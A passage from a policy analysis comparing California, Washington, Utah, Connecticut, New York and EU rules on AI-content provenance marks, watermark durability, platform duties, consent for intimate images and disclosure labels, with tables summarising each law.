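AB 2713 requires these platforms to indicate whether provenance data *identifies* content as AI-generated or captured by a device, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). A draft published by CalMatters would have required them to indicate reliably whether the content *was* AI-generated or captured, which no platform can do. Under the enacted wording, a platform could label the Nikon-signed AI image of a pug "the record identifies this as a camera capture". That label would be correct about the record, although the picture is synthetic. The new wording is an improvement, provided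 that the platform's label keeps the words "the record identifies".

The same provision still requires platforms to show users enough information to identify the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". The Act does not define authenticity. The word "or" probably lets a platform comply by showing origin alone, but a designer who took the phrase literally could label a photograph of a staged flood "authentic".

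The rule against stripping marks also doesn't stop platforms from breaking them. Platforms routinely recompress pictures. If a platform kept the C2PA record in the recompressed file, it would not have stripped anything, but a validator would find that the record no longer matched the picture. Platforms can ignore marks that don't work with a widely adopted standard, so they may have no duty to act on a proprietary watermark.

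AB 2713 extends the rule to content that people download from a platform, the point at which auditors found most marks missing. The bill began as a response to copyright owners, who feared that a right to download content with its provenance data would encourage piracy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026). Platforms may now offer a download of the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, which also makes it a little harder to move a genuine record onto a fake.

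Cameras first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must by default embed a mark giving the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, as far as current standards allow. Users can switch this off. The Act does not require the mark to include a location or the photographer's name.

### Washington's definition of provenance data

The other three states ask less of AI companies. All four laws cover images, video and audio but not text.

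| | California | Washington | Utah | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that the public can use in the state | More than 1 million monthly users | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million monthly users |
| What the mark must convey | Provider, system, date, identifier, creation or alteration | Whether the provider's AI created or materially altered the content | Date, plus a signature proving AI use or a device maker's name | Same as Washington |
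| Durability | Permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove, if feasible | Difficult to remove, by reasonable methods | No requirement | Same as Washington |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels | Attorney General | Division of Consumer Protection | Attorney General |
| In force from | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September | 1 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |

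The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) defines provenance data as data placed in content or its metadata "for the purpose of verifying" the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". California used almost the same words until SB 1000 changed the definition to information about origin and modifications, in a format that follows a recognised standard. Utah and Connecticut still use similar wording to Washington's.

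Washington's definition implies that marks can show more than they do, at least to a reader who takes "authenticity" in its everyday sense. Signed records can support claims about origin and editing history, but they show authenticity only in C2PA's narrow sense. Most watermarks can't show even that, yet Washington accepts them as provenance data.

Washington's definition creates no duty by itself. The duty comes in the next section, which requires the data to let a user assess whether the provider's AI created or materially altered the content. That duty concerns origin, which a mark can indicate. But few members of the public will read that section, and a company could truthfully advertise that its marks meet a legal standard for verifying authenticity. Washington could delete the word "authenticity" from its definition, as California did, without changing what the law requires.

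Washington's law requires providers to use "commercially and technically reasonable" methods to make the data difficult to remove, but it automatically counts a common technical standard such as C2PA as compliant. A generator could therefore comply with Washington's law using a record that is lost when someone takes a screenshot, though that record alone might not comply with California's.

Washington also exempts systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. The exemption is sensible for compression but more doubtful for AI upscaling, which adds detail that the camera never recorded. If someone enlarges a blurred photograph of a flood and the software wrongly turns an unreadable street sign into "Mill Road", the picture now shows a false location, and the tool had no duty to mark it.

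According to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), a witness from the Washington Technology Industry Association opposed the bill while it still required a free checking tool and a detailed latent disclosure, then spoke in favour a week or so later, after a Senate committee had removed both. The Attorney General's office warned that it would need investigative powers that earlier drafts had contained. Only that office can enforce the law by suing under the state's consumer protection act, so the law's effect will depend on how many cases it can afford to bring.

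### Utah: proof by signature, and a separate law on consent

The provenance act in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) requires AI providers to embed the time and date. They must also add either a digital signature "sufficient to prove" whether generative AI made or substantially changed the file, or the name of the company that made the camera or other recording device.

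The reference to a device manufacturer makes sense in the act's section on cameras but looks like a copying error in the section on AI providers. Read literally, the latter section lets a company that alters a Nikon photograph with AI comply by embedding the word "Nikon" and the date, with no mention of AI.

The phrase "sufficient to prove" overstates how much a signature can establish. A generator's signature is good evidence of AI use if the reader trusts the company and its key, but the absence of a signature proves little. Utah's law also uses the phrase for cameras, although a Nikon Z6 III has already signed an AI-generated image.

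Utah requires large platforms to detect standard-compliant provenance data and let users inspect it, and bars them from knowingly stripping it. The camera rules apply to devices produced for sale from 1 January 2028, and a maker may let users turn the mark off. The Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah's chief information officer must also set provenance standards for the public web pages of state agencies where fraudulent media could do substantial harm. The record must identify the tool, the date, the content and any earlier versions. It does not have to name the agency or the official who approved the content, which is what residents would most want to check about a picture on a state agency's page.

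The same bill creates a separate law on consent. From 1 January 2027, an AI service may not distribute a fabricated intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's prior consent. Consent must be freely given, with full knowledge of the nature and purpose of the image. It covers only one image, and the person can revoke it at any time. The service must check the person's identity "with reasonable accuracy" and keep a record for at least seven years. The injured person can sue for damages. A service that blocks such images altogether does not need a consent system.

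This definition comes closer than any provenance standard to treating consent as a specific person's agreement to a specific use. Utah's law leaves the record of that agreement with the service rather than in the file, so a revocation can take effect, and the legal duty applies whether or not the image has a valid mark. In the case of the man who turned a colleague's holiday photograph into a sexual picture, the provenance act would ensure that the picture identified AI use, and the consent act would make the service liable for supplying it, unless the service qualified for that act's safe harbour.

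### Connecticut and New York

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) closely follows Washington's law. Large AI providers must include provenance data as far as is commercially and technically reasonable, and use reasonable methods, including C2PA's standard, to make that data difficult to tamper with, remove or "disassociate" from the content. A violation is an unfair trade practice, and only the Attorney General can act on it. The act sets no duties for platforms or cameras, so for now a Connecticut resident who opens a marked image on a platform may see no sign of the mark. The act does ask a working group to propose a law requiring social media sites to signal when they are showing synthetic content.

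New York's equivalent is not yet law. *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate*, from the sponsor's office, describes three duties: AI providers must attach provenance data, large platforms must preserve it, and state agencies must attach it where practicable. The office promised "clear demarcations between what is real and fake online", the same "fake" and "real" scheme as the California committee's. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed similar rules in her January budget. When Pluribus News published *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026), the Legislature had passed a bill of this kind, but Hochul had not signed it. No signature or veto has been reported since, so New York should not count as a fifth state.

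Hochul vetoed a bill that came closer to addressing whether AI output is true. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it would have made AI platforms warn users that the information they receive may be inaccurate. Its two sponsors acted after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against state legislators, including them. Hochul objected that the rule would apply to artistic content that nobody intends as fact, which might violate free-speech protections. The warning would also have been of little use to readers, because a notice on every answer can't help anyone tell the false answers from the true ones.

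### Laws that make the speaker label the message

Other laws put the duty on whoever uses the content. Since 9 June 2026, an advertiser in New York must conspicuously disclose a "synthetic performer", meaning digitally created media that appear as a real person. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only for translation, and advertisements for films or games that themselves feature synthetic performers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the law, while advertising agencies complained that it created uncertainty and burdened brands.

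The advertiser attests to how a picture is used, which often can't be determined when the picture is generated. The same picture of a smiling woman holding an umbrella could end up in an insurance advertisement or on a private birthday card. The advertiser knows how it used the picture, has its name on the campaign and is easy to find. The label also remains useful if someone strips the picture's hidden marks, since the advertiser must add it to the finished advertisement. But the label covers only the performer, so a correctly labelled insurance advertisement can still make false claims about flood coverage.

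California has tried speaker labels for elections with AB 2355, which requires clear disclosures on campaign material that AI has altered. According to the California committee's analysis, two companion laws from 2024 went further. AB 2839 prohibits distributing certain deceptively altered election material, and AB 2655 requires platforms to remove or label it. Court proceedings have blocked both. A campaign that uses AI to draw Mill Road under water can comply with AB 2355 by disclosing the AI, but voters would still need other evidence to know whether the mayor let the road flood.

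### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Davis Polk describes as effective from 2 August 2026, reaches further than any of the state laws because it covers text as well as images, video and audio. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under that exception, a publisher's authorization can replace a statement of origin. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to mark and detect content. In a statement included in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the code's working group on marking credited California's Act with an "instrumental role"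 in their work and called the two sets of rules aligned. The statement predates SB 1000's changes to California's Act.

### Federal moves against state laws

On 11 December 2025, hours after Hochul signed the synthetic performer law, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to set up a body to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). Its goal is a single national framework with minimal burdens on companies. The order does not repeal state laws, which stay in force until a court or Congress overrides them.

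Labels on advertisements may be safer from challenge than marks on all AI output. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) suggests that the administration may consider advertising disclosures and protections for people's names and likenesses to fall outside the order. It does not suggest the same about provenance mandates, which apply directly to AI developers.

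State and federal policy have since moved further apart. At the end of September 2026, as California's governor considered the latest bills, AI company executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If Congress turned that approach into a statute overriding state laws, marks would again depend mainly on companies' choices, at least outside Europe.

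### Whether to require marks now

The best argument for a mandate is that marks are useful only when they are common. In the newsroom example, where 20% of incoming images are AI-made and a quarter of those have a findable mark, an image with no detected mark has a 16% chance of being AI-made. If laws led generators to mark 90% of AI-made images, 90% of those marks survived, and detectors still found five-sixths of the surviving marks, that chance would fall to about 7.5%. Only a rule that binds both generators and platforms could plausibly achieve this, which favours California's design over Washington's and Connecticut's.

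WITNESS argues that under partial compliance, if some AI content has a clear mark and other content that looks the same has none, the public learns that marks are unreliable. Supporters in Washington added that companies already have the tools and that a disclosure restricts nobody's content.

Opponents reply that the tools aren't ready. Becker himself told the Assembly committee that some methods can't yet withstand attacks or ordinary file compression. The committee's analysis also describes the risk of a reversal attack, in which someone runs a real video through an AI system only to add a watermark. The more people trust compulsory marks, the more useful that trick becomes to forgers. Golaszewski and colleagues at UMBC had already advised against relying on C2PA for legal evidence, yet Washington's law treats the standard as sufficient. A company that meets the legal minimum also has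 less reason to adopt something better.

Disclosure laws also face a free-speech objection. An opponent of Washington's bill argued that it differs from a nutrition-label law because it would embed the government's message in a user's own speech. Witnesses against the bill included one from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The objection is stronger against a visible notice on a satirical cartoon than against a hidden record of which program drew it. It is also stronger when the law compels a judgment about a file's reliability rather than a plain fact about the file, as Hochul's veto illustrates.

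Some burdens fall on people who had little part in the problem. With no user threshold, a student who releases a small image generator in California has the same duties as Google. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted an exemption for business customers, whose output a provider may neither see nor control, and Washington and Connecticut granted one.

There is a good case for requiring large providers to disclose a file's origin, even with today's imperfect marks, because a marked file gives an investigator a lead and marking costs the provider little. The case for presenting the same marks as a way to tell real from fake is much weaker. Lawmakers could cheaply reduce the risk that people will use the marks that way by removing "authenticity" from the definitions, requiring a mark to state whether AI created or altered a file, and funding tests of what viewers conclude from the labels.

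The table compares each law with the five properties. "Yes" means that the law requires someone to attest to or record the property, though what they attest or record may still be false.

| Law | Integrity | Origin | Authorization | Consent | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AI generators | Partly: the mark must resist tampering | Yes: provider, system and date | No | Only for a user's own data in the mark | No |
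| California, platforms from 2027 | Partly: platforms must show or link to available records | Yes: what the record identifies | No | No | No, despite the word "authenticity" |
| California, cameras from 2028 | No | Yes: maker, device and date | No | No | No |
| Washington and Connecticut | Partly: the mark must resist tampering | Yes: whether the provider's AI was involved | No | No | No, despite the word "authenticity" |
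| Utah, provenance act | No | Yes, with a gap in the wording | No | No | No, despite the word "authenticity" |
| Utah, intimate images act | No | No | No | Yes: the service keeps the record | No |
| New York, synthetic performers | No | Yes: the advertiser discloses AI performers | No | No | No |
| EU, Article 50 | No | Yes, including for text | Partly: editorial responsibility can replace a text label | No | No |
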